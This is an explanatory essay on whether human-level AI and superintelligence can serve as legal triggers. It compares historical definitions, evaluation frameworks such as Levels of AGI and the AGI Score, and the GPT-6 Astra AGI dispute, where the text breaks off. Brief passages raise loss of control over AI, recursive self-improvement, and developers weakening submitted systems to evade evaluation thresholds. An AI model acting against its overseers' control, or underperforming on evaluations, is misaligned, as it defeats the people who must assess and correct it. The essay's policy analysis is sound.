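# Human-level AI and superintelligence as legal categories

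## What human-level AI and superintelligence mean, and how AI law sorts risks

Human-level AI matches people across most cognitive tasks. It is most often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a name that emphasizes breadth rather than skill in one field. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive fields. Researchers have long used both ideas as milestones for dating forecasts and setting goals. Since 2025, legislators have begun to write them into bills as legal triggers, meaning facts that make a duty or a ban apply to somebody.

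Most AI law in force relies on triggers other than human-level AI or superintelligence, such as a system's purpose, the amount of computing used to train it, or the size of the company behind it. A regulator can find a company's size in its accounts, but can't determine whether a system is "human-level" without first settling which humans to compare it with, on which tasks, and how reliably it must perform. The people who coined and refined these terms settled those points differently.

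### Where the terms come from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the Oxford statistician I. J. Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". This process is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how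 to keep it under control. If it is not, the result is what researchers now call loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

Good's argument requires a much narrower range of abilities than his definition does. A machine that wrote bad poetry and gave bad legal advice could still start an intelligence explosion if it were very good at designing machines. So a law aimed at the explosion would cover different systems from a law aimed at machines that meet Good's definition.

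Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed the best-known practical test of human-level AI in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably, according to the passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. He meant jobs of every kind. The sample list he showed to Stanford students includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor (Nilsson 2008, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*).

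Nilsson also made a choice that matters for law by proposing to test only whether people have the capability to automate jobs, not whether they have done so. One reason was that many of today's jobs will vanish anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), records this change and describes a possible test, with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. The essay concedes that probably no single human could pass them all. "Human-level" in Nilsson's sense therefore refers to the abilities of a whole workforce rather than those of any one person.

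The standard argument for requiring one system that can do many jobs, instead of a separate program for each, is that narrow programs handle new problems poorly. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with two IBM machines. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions but wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier in the United States could have answered. MIRI imagines combining many such programs into a "Kludge AI", which would be superhuman at a few tasks, terrible at most, and still unable to apply what it learned in one field to another. Nilsson also wanted educable systems, which people could teach a new job. A large enough kludge might still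 pass an employment test that looked only at exam results.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. An IQ score ranks a person against a group. They argued that this kind of ranking works poorly for machines because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the whole population changes as technology advances. They wanted an absolute measure, and in words they defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

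The mathematics behind the phrase is less forbidding than it looks. An agent (the thing under test) sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The agent's score in an environment $\mu$, written $V_\mu^\pi$ for an agent $\pi$, is the total reward it can expect there, with the total capped at 1. Universal intelligence is then the sum of these scores over all computable environments, with simple environments weighing more than complicated ones:

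$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. The weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Critics have objected to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the way *Universal Intelligence* ties intelligence to good decisions across many settings, but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that such proposals present a choice about which abilities are worth having as if it were purely technical. Legg himself acknowledged, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), that building a real test from the measure is not straightforward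 because it is only asymptotically computable (a computer can approach the value but never finish the calculation).

The definition of superintelligence that most people now have in mind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which applies the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly superior in the quality of its thinking.

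These forms would be difficult to cover in a statute. Ten thousand copies of a competent system, working together day and night, might amount to a collective superintelligence even though no single copy would seem superintelligent. If a statute attaches its duties to "a model" and an inspector tests one copy, that copy may pass without any cheating.

### The definitions in use now

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects the definitions that forecasters and companies use today. The standard in OpenAI's founding charter is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and some recent forecasting models use a stricter target, "top human-expert dominating AI" (TED-AI). The table lists these alongside the older definitions.

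| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | Ability or actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Ability |
| Nilsson's employment test | People who do the job acceptably | Paid jobs, manual ones included | Ability to automate the jobs |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans in general, by a wide margin | Virtually all domains of interest | Ability |
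| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", not further specified | Most economically valuable work | Task performance |
| HLMI, in one common wording | A typical human | Most human professions | Ability |
| TED-AI | The best human professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Ability |

Differences in the first column alone can greatly change what counts as human-level AI. A system that writes contracts as well as a typical solicitor has reached human level by the HLMI wording in the table, but may be far from it by the TED-AI standard, which requires it to match the best solicitors and also to learn new skills and adapt to new situations as flexibly as they do. The charter does not specify a reference group.

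The range of tasks varies just as much, sometimes between uses of the same term. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. Their second chapter sets a much lower standard, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They disclose that language models wrote most of their prose under human review, and that the drafts sometimes conflated distinct concepts. They also paraphrase the charter's standard as work "at or above human level", where the charter uses the word "outperform". This slip hardly matters in a forecast, but it could in a contract or a statute, because AI could match humans years before it outperforms them.

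What a system can do also differs from what people use it for. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then enters widely used products, and later affects productivity, labour markets or national security. The gaps between these stages can be long. When American factories switched to electricity, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. The gaps can also be short, since software spreads through cloud services almost at once. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

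In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment in one passage, but in another they attribute the 69-year gap to how the survey framed the question. If framing explains most of the gap, the respondents did not have a firm view of either milestone, and the gap is a poor guide to the difference between them.

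Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude from this sort of disagreement that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's goal. They argue that a shared word creates an "illusion of consensus", and that a vague target makes claims about reaching it hard to refute. The second problem matters more to a court, which must be able to find that a company has not crossed a line. The first argument is weaker than it seems, because privacy and fairness are also contested concepts, as the same paper points out, and legislatures regulate both. Differing definitions also don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people who agree on the definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

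### Sorting by risk

Much AI law sorts risks by how a system is used rather than how capable it is. A risk tier is a class of AI uses that a law groups by expected harm and subjects to the same duties. For example, a program might read written records about people and rank them. If a hobby club uses it to suggest chess partners, the law leaves the club alone. If an employer uses the same program to rank job applicants, a bad ranking can deprive someone of a livelihood, so the law requires the supplier to test the program, keep records and make sure that a person can overrule the result. If a government uses it to score citizens on their general conduct and withholds services from those with the lowest scores, the law forbids the use outright.

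*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, dates the practice of thinking about AI in terms of decisions and risks instead of capabilities to around 2018. The European Union's AI Act is now the best-known example of this approach.

Risk tiers are workable because somebody can usually say what a system is for. Lawyers call the use that a provider declares for its system the intended purpose. Unlike a program for ranking job applicants, a system that can do almost any desk task has no single purpose to declare. The ranking program could also become far more able than any human recruiter without leaving its tier, because its use would be the same. That suits someone worried about biased hiring, but it leaves out capability, which is what matters to someone worried about superintelligence.

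### What makes a good legal definition

Drafters first struggle with how broad to make a definition. In the closing chapter of the handbook, published by Aspen Digital, Nicholas Garcia describes the same difficulty in law after law: a definition must not be so narrow that companies easily evade it, nor so broad that it covers ordinary software. The US Congress's first legal definition of AI, in the defence authorisation act of 2018, is broad, with five separate formulations. One covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition or planning, and another covers systems designed to think or act like a human. American law has therefore compared AI with people since 2018, though by resemblance rather than level of ability. Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on the act, judges that the drafters chose comprehensiveness over precision. That was reasonable for a text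 meant to give the Defense Department a common vocabulary and support its budgets, but a ban using the same definition would have covered nearly any intelligent system.

Precision is separate from breadth, and most definitions of superintelligence are imprecise. Terms such as "most", "virtually all" and "greatly exceeds" allow two honest experts to disagree about the same test results. Even a perfectly precise definition is useless to an inspector if nobody can check whether a system meets it, as with Legg and Hutter's formula.

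Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, does better on both counts, which explains much of its appeal to legislators. But Sarma and colleagues call compute thresholds crude, since the amount of computing does not determine what a model can do, developers can train to just below the line, and the figures are often proprietary. Drafters must choose between the abilities that worry people, which are hard to check, and stand-ins that a regulator can check.

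A definition also has to last, and MIRI uses chess as a cautionary example. In 1958, leading AI researchers thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1976, Good still wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace of" machine ultraintelligence. If a legislature had relied on his view and made top-level chess a legal trigger, Deep Blue, a machine built only to play chess, would have met it in 1997.

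Actual statutes have become outdated in similar ways. American telecommunications law developed around voice calls over dedicated circuits, which made later data networks difficult to classify. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a definition of AI in 2019 and had to revise it after ChatGPT appeared. By contrast, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill, covered "automated decision systems" regardless of the technology they used, and its definition needed no update.

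The wording of US statutes has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the courts' practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Aspen Digital argues that Congress must therefore get definitions right in the statute itself, because it can no longer leave them to agencies.

Garcia advises that lawmakers should sometimes not define AI at all. He writes that AI rarely creates an entirely new risk. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception are all older than the technology, and a law against the harm itself will remain useful longer than any description of the tool. He is probably right about those harms. The case for putting superintelligence into a statute rests on a different harm, the loss of control over a system more capable than its makers. That harm has no older counterpart in law, and if a rule applies only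 after it occurs, there may be nobody left in a position to enforce the rule. Whether readers find Garcia's advice sufficient depends mostly on how seriously they take that possibility.

### Four questions and an invented system

Garcia also observes that the definition of AI often does less work than the terms around it, such as "developer" or "high-risk system". Reading a definition of superintelligence by itself would therefore give a poor idea of the law. Four questions bring out the rest:

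- What is measured? It may be an ability, a purpose, an amount of computing or a company's revenue.
- Who decides that a system has crossed the line? The developer, a regulator and a court would not always agree.
- When does the rule take effect: before training, at release, or after something has gone wrong?
- What follows? The consequence may be a form to file, or it may be a prohibition.

Nilsson's employment test answers only the first. Nobody holds the office of examiner, and nothing happens on the day a machine passes.

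To make the answers easier to compare, suppose that a firm with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained an AI system with 8 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute). The system matches the median professional on 80% of the desk tasks the firm has tested it on, but it keeps no memory between tasks. In tests, it breaks into computer systems without help. It also does well-defined AI research under human direction. The firm used it internally for three months before releasing it.

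This example system is clearly not superintelligent by Good's definition or Bostrom's, and it falls short of TED-AI because it matches the median professional, who is far below the best. Whether it is human-level is harder to say. If a desk job consists of ten separate tasks and the system's failures are random, it can do all ten tasks in 0.8^10 of the jobs, or about 11%. If the failures instead cluster in one job out of five, it can do 80% of the jobs completely. The same test score could therefore mean that the system can do most desk jobs or hardly any, even before considering manual jobs such as roofing. The system seems to fail the charter's definition, since it matches professionals but does not outperform them, though it might meet the RAND paraphrase. Nilsson would presumably have objected to its missing memory, because people cannot teach a job to a system that forgets every lesson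 by the next task.

None of these verdicts depends on the system's ability to break into computers, which might worry a legislator more than anything else on the list. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI under any definition. For that reason, several AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability in one field, such as cyberattack, at which extra safeguards are required. The system could already break into computers during the three months when only the firm's own staff were using it, and a law that takes effect at release would not have applied to it then.

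## Two research frameworks that measure distance from human level

Since 2023, two groups of researchers have tried to define human level precisely enough to measure how far an AI system is from it, by specifying which people to compare the system with and on which tasks. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ranks a system by the share of people it outperforms. A group of 33 authors, led from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, scores it from 0% to 100%, where 100% is human level.

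Both groups measure AI against people. Shane Legg, who in 2007 wanted a definition of intelligence that did not depend on comparison with humans, is an author of both of Google DeepMind's frameworks. His earlier formula cannot be computed exactly, whereas a laboratory can recruit and test a few thousand people.

### Ranking systems against skilled adults

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed the first framework, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". It is modelled on the scale of driving automation, which gave engineers and policymakers clear terms for discussing cars that drive themselves only some of the time. The framework sorts AI systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

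| Level | Performance on a task | Narrow system at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
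| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for instance, a system must do at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. In his 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd defends this choice by arguing that employers hire specialists, so beating people picked at random proves little.

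A general system is assigned a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. These must include metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional, so a system could qualify as a Competent AGI even if it couldn't do the work of Nilsson's roofer's helper. But Morris and colleagues agree with Nilsson that an ability should count even if nobody uses it. They worry that legal and social obstacles to deployment would otherwise distort the measurement.

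Morris and colleagues expected general systems to perform better at some tasks than others. In September 2023, they rated the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, and Emerging overall. According to Todd, a 2025 update of the paper still placed the field at Emerging.

The levels also show that two people who both say "AGI" may mean systems two levels apart, depending on which older definition they use. The 2001 idea of AGI that Legg helped to popularise is a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Morris and colleagues place it at Competent, but think the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Virtuoso better.

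Morris and colleagues define superintelligence as a general system at Level 5, one that does a wide range of tasks better than any human. Bostrom's definition requires a machine to exceed people greatly, while a Level 5 system could be only slightly better than the best human at each task. Morris and colleagues add that such a system might have skills that people lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

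A separate scale describes how much control people hand over to AI. It has six autonomy levels: no AI, AI as a tool (checking grammar), as a consultant (summarising documents on request), as a collaborator, as an expert that leads the work while a human gives guidance, and as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels practical, but designers and users still choose which level to use. A hospital could reasonably use a Virtuoso system only as a consultant. The risks vary by level, from over-trust in a consultant to misalignment and concentrated power with an agent. A law could regulate the choice of autonomy level much more easily than the underlying capability, because the firm knows which level it chose.

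Morris and colleagues propose no actual test, but they call for a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. They do not specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. It is easier to show that a system has *not* reached a level than to show that it has, because testers need only find tasks that people typically manage and the system does not.

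### From one rank to a profile of ten

Three years later, the same laboratory tried to fill this gap with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the open-ended list of tasks with ten cognitive faculties drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and the executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any one of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

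The evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty. This gives a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty, because a badly written prompt can lower a score and a system can give very different answers to the same question on different runs.

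Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as able to match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is an overstatement, because the half it beats on memory need not be the same people as the half it beats on reasoning. If the faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would beat only 0.5^10 of people, or about one in a thousand, on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well short of half.

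The comparison group has also changed since 2023. "Levels of AGI" compared systems with people skilled at each task, whereas Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. A system that knew as much law as an average solicitor would rank near the middle of the older scale but near the top of the new sample, because most adults have never studied law. Both choices are defensible, but a statute that defined human level as "the median human, as measured by Google DeepMind" would have changed meaning between the two papers.

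So far the framework has produced no ratings. Burnell and colleagues plot only three hypothetical systems because, they say, good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the existing good tests are public. They are working with academics to build private tests.

### Adding up an AGI Score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) rate actual AI systems in *A Definition of AGI*. They count a system as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its mental abilities, and they score systems against this standard using versions of the tests that psychologists give to people.

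They chose which abilities to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Psychologists built it through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who score well on recalling long lists also score well on recalling stories, both tests probably draw on a common ability. Drawing on more than a century of such work, CHC divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and many narrow ones, such as induction. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-to-one now follow its design, explicitly or not.

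The theory appeals to Hendrycks and colleagues because its tests isolate abilities. On an ordinary benchmark, broad knowledge can mask a system's poor memory. But factor analysis finds abilities in which people differ, so something that nearly every adult does equally well barely shows up, even though a machine might be unable to do it. Todd similarly suspects that a system scoring 100% might still not be AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to test.

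Each of the ten domains counts for 10 percentage points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what others know or believe), one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. The AGI Score is the sum of all the points. The last column of the table shows invented scores for the example system.

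| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Example system (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 9 |
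| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **78** |

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30 points more than its GPT-4. It gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in speed, retrieval and long-term memory storage. On speed, both models earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for tasks such as moving a mouse pointer or reacting to an image. On retrieval, both could produce ideas quickly, but neither earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). Neither could store anything new for the long term, so they couldn't recall a grocery list from the previous day's conversation.

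Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of profile "jagged". They warn that developers hide the gaps with workarounds, such as having a model reread a huge amount of text every time it starts work because it cannot remember it. This is slow and expensive, and it fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated context.

A system might earn the missing points through a cleverer workaround, writing notes to an external file and looking them up later. *A Definition of AGI* measures storage by whether a system can recall stories, preferences and procedures after a delay, and such a file could be enough for that. In *Continual Learning*, Henning grants that mastering the file would be significant progress towards what the domain measures, but argues that it is not yet learning. A clerk with a complete diary can look up every past mistake and still repeat it. If Henning is right, a system could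 fill the most obvious gap in the table without gaining the ability that makes the gap important.

The scores are out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models. The best score on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. There is no way to convert that gain into AGI Score points, particularly in memory. Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it act as an agent, but he strongly doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

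*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) presented the 57% score as a sign that the field was already halfway to AGI and would mostly need ordinary research and engineering for the rest. Khoja, one of the framework's 33 authors, put the chance of a score of at least 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and he later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. However, "halfway" is a loose reading of the score. A point for moving a mouse quickly counts as much as a point for remembering a story, but nothing suggests that they are equally hard to earn.

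### The example system on both scales

The example system gets full marks for knowledge, writing and mathematics because it is strong at desk work. It gets zero for storage because it keeps no memory between tasks. Its total of 78 is well above GPT-5's 57, and someone who saw only the total would probably think it was most of the way to human level in everything.

A second invented system scores 7 in every domain. Its total is 70, eight points lower, but it would remember on Friday what a colleague taught it on Monday, and it might well be more useful for most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Their example is a system with a total of 90% and a zero in storage, which they describe as having a form of "amnesia". They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, but that comparison fits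 badly with a sum, in which high scores make up for low ones.

Google DeepMind's newer framework gives no total score, but it could still hide the same gap. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a single faculty that includes both knowledge of facts and recall of particular events. The example system stores an enormous number of facts but no events from earlier tasks. If testers averaged the results within the faculty, which Burnell and colleagues mention as the simplest method, the system could score above the human median for memory. A more careful report would list the parts separately.

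"Levels of AGI" rates the system less favorably. A lawyer for the firm's competitors might call it a Competent AGI, because it matches the median professional on 80% of the desk tasks tested, and 80% is "most" in ordinary English. The firm's lawyer would have the better case for a lower rating. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be very high, the firm chose the tasks itself, and the system forgets everything between tasks, so it can hardly be said to learn new skills. The system is therefore rated Emerging, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023. The levels are so coarse that one rating covers both a chatbot that was weak at mathematics and a system that does most desk tasks as well as a typical professional.

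### Whether a statute could adopt either scale

A legislature could cite one of these scales instead of writing its own definition. The month "Levels of AGI" appeared, Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested this in his newsletter, *Import AI 348*. He thought that since rough human performance is measurable, people defining AGI in policy might now cite the paper and move on to larger questions.

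Human performance can be measured, but someone has to choose which people to measure, and that choice is hardest at the top of the scale. Level 5 requires a system to outperform 100% of humans, which no sample can establish. If a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, up to 0.3% of the population could still be better than it, at the usual 95% level of confidence. In a country with 100 million adults, that is 300,000 people. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in a footnote, where they prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. In chess, a court could look at a match against the world champion, but there is no equivalent test for negotiating leases or managing a building site.

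Hendrycks and colleagues compare systems with an idealised person. They explain that a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered every tested dimension, rather than somebody with a college degree. Presumably few graduates could explain a pose in Greek sculpture, solve an integral and spot a wrong note. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Until someone gives the full set of tests to a sample of well-educated adults, a defendant could argue that the statute's "human level" is above the level of most humans.

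The comparison also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. One reader of Todd's essay objected that a mathematician is far more capable with a pencil than without one, and more capable still with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues say that people and systems should have the same tools. Morris and colleagues leave the matter open, but point out that the fair comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver who has modern safety aids. If the people in the sample are allowed to use AI, human level will rise every time AI improves, and a system might never pass it.

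A system's score depends as much on the weights as on the people it is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and concede that other schemes could be reasonable. The example system earns 78 of the 90 points available outside memory storage, or 86.7%. If storage counted for 30% of the total instead of 10%, the system's score would be 0.7 × 86.7, or about 61. If storage did not count at all, the score would be about 87. Whether a law that applied to systems above 75 covered this one would therefore depend on the weight given to storage. CHC provides no basis for setting that weight, since the theory identifies which abilities exist but not how much each should count.

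An alternative is to set a minimum in every domain, as *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes. Its index awards a level only if a system's worst result in each family of tests, such as reasoning or memory, clears that family's threshold. With a minimum of 5 points per domain, the example system would fail despite its 78 points, and the system with 7 points in every domain would pass.

That seems closer to what people mean by "general", but it would be easy to escape as a legal trigger, because a low score in any one domain could keep a system below the threshold. A firm could stay outside the law by leaving one faculty undeveloped, perhaps by withholding a memory module, and still sell a system that was superhuman at everything else. If the domain scores were added together instead, doing this would lower the total by at most ten points.

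Both groups assume that developers want high scores. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that companies train on the test questions to inflate their scores, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar ones. Burnell and colleagues go further with private tasks and outside auditors. These defences are sensible if the assumption holds. Once a high score brings duties or a ban, however, a company wants a low one, and rewording the questions does not stop it from submitting a deliberately weakened version of its system. Private tasks would also be awkward to use in a trial, because a company facing a ban would expect to see the test its system supposedly passed.

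Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, with its built-in tools and modules, instead of the bare model. That would help against a firm that submits one version for testing and sells another. It does not settle what to do about a memory module that a customer can add after the inspection.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, assessed how well such definitions would serve as public standards. He graded them high, partial or low on five criteria, and separately recorded who wrote each one, who certifies a result and who may revise the rule. *A Definition of AGI* received "high" for testability, breadth and naming its comparison group. "Levels of AGI" matched it on breadth and scored higher on clarity about the role of autonomy, but received only "partial" for testability because it doesn't include a test. Both received "partial"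 for stability over time. He did all the grading himself and calls for independent graders to check it. His "high" for the comparison group in *A Definition of AGI* looks generous, given that the well-educated adult is an ideal.

His stronger objection is that a century of research shows that CHC tests measure particular abilities in people, but does not establish that they measure the same abilities in machines. Psychologists can learn about a person's working memory by asking them to repeat a list of digits, because people find this difficult. A language model that has the digits in front of it as text may be doing something quite different when it repeats them. Hendrycks and colleagues do not answer this objection when they discuss the limits of their tests, including their bias towards English.

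Deciding who controls revisions may be the harder problem for a legislature. The benchmark that Morris and colleagues imagine would keep changing as testers agree on new tasks, but they don't say who the testers are. If Google DeepMind does the testing, it would be setting the threshold for rules that apply to itself. Hendrycks and colleagues instead let anybody grade a system from their descriptions and leave readers to judge whether the grader was reasonable. That works in a scientific debate, but in court each side would have its own expert and its own score.

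A legislature could write one edition of a scale into the statute, but that edition might become outdated, as a chess test written in 1976 would have. It could instead adopt the scale "as revised", which would let the scale's authors change what the law covers without a vote. Aguilera Briones wants public institutions to have "definitional sovereignty", the capacity to contest, certify and revise an imported definition in a publicly accountable way. An agency with its own testers could do that, and would then have little need to borrow a threshold from a research paper.

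Even a perfect comparison with humans would not measure how dangerous a system is. The example system can break into computers without help, but its AGI Score would still be 78 if it could not, because none of the ten domains covers hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues would not regard this as a flaw, because they define several dangerous kinds of AI separately. These include "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and "Recursive AI", which can do all of AI research without people. They note that such systems may arrive before or after AGI. They also define superintelligence, using Bostrom's words, but give no test for it. The AGI Score could not serve as one, because a system that solves problems no mathematician can solve gets the same ten points for mathematics as a well-educated adult.

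Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with job losses and expect most of the concerns about human extinction to arise at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. They also lean towards including dangerous skills, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in the benchmark, provided that testers work in a sealed environment. But because the test covers only "most" tasks, a system can become Competent without any of the dangerous skills, or have several and remain Emerging, as the example system does. Burnell and colleagues consider what a system can do and leave out what it tends to do, which they call its propensities, but they say that regulators will need to know about both.

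Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to settle whether AGI has arrived must avoid false positives, while one meant to trigger protective measures early can reasonably tolerate some. A company has a serious grievance if a mistaken score gets its product banned, but loses only some time and money if the mistake leads to extra security tests. An uncertain measurement may therefore be good enough to require testing but much too weak to justify a ban.

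## The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on it as the first AGI. His most striking evidence was its score on a test from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. ARC Prize published its own analysis the same day and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. OpenAI and ARC Prize had no agreed definition of AGI, and nobody was responsible for settling the question.

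### What OpenAI claimed

Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI itself did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*).

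Earlier in 2026, Brockman put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected a system with uneven abilities that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. That description is testable, since somebody could list such tasks and try them. In September he pointed to Astra's speed at filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, and to its benchmark score.

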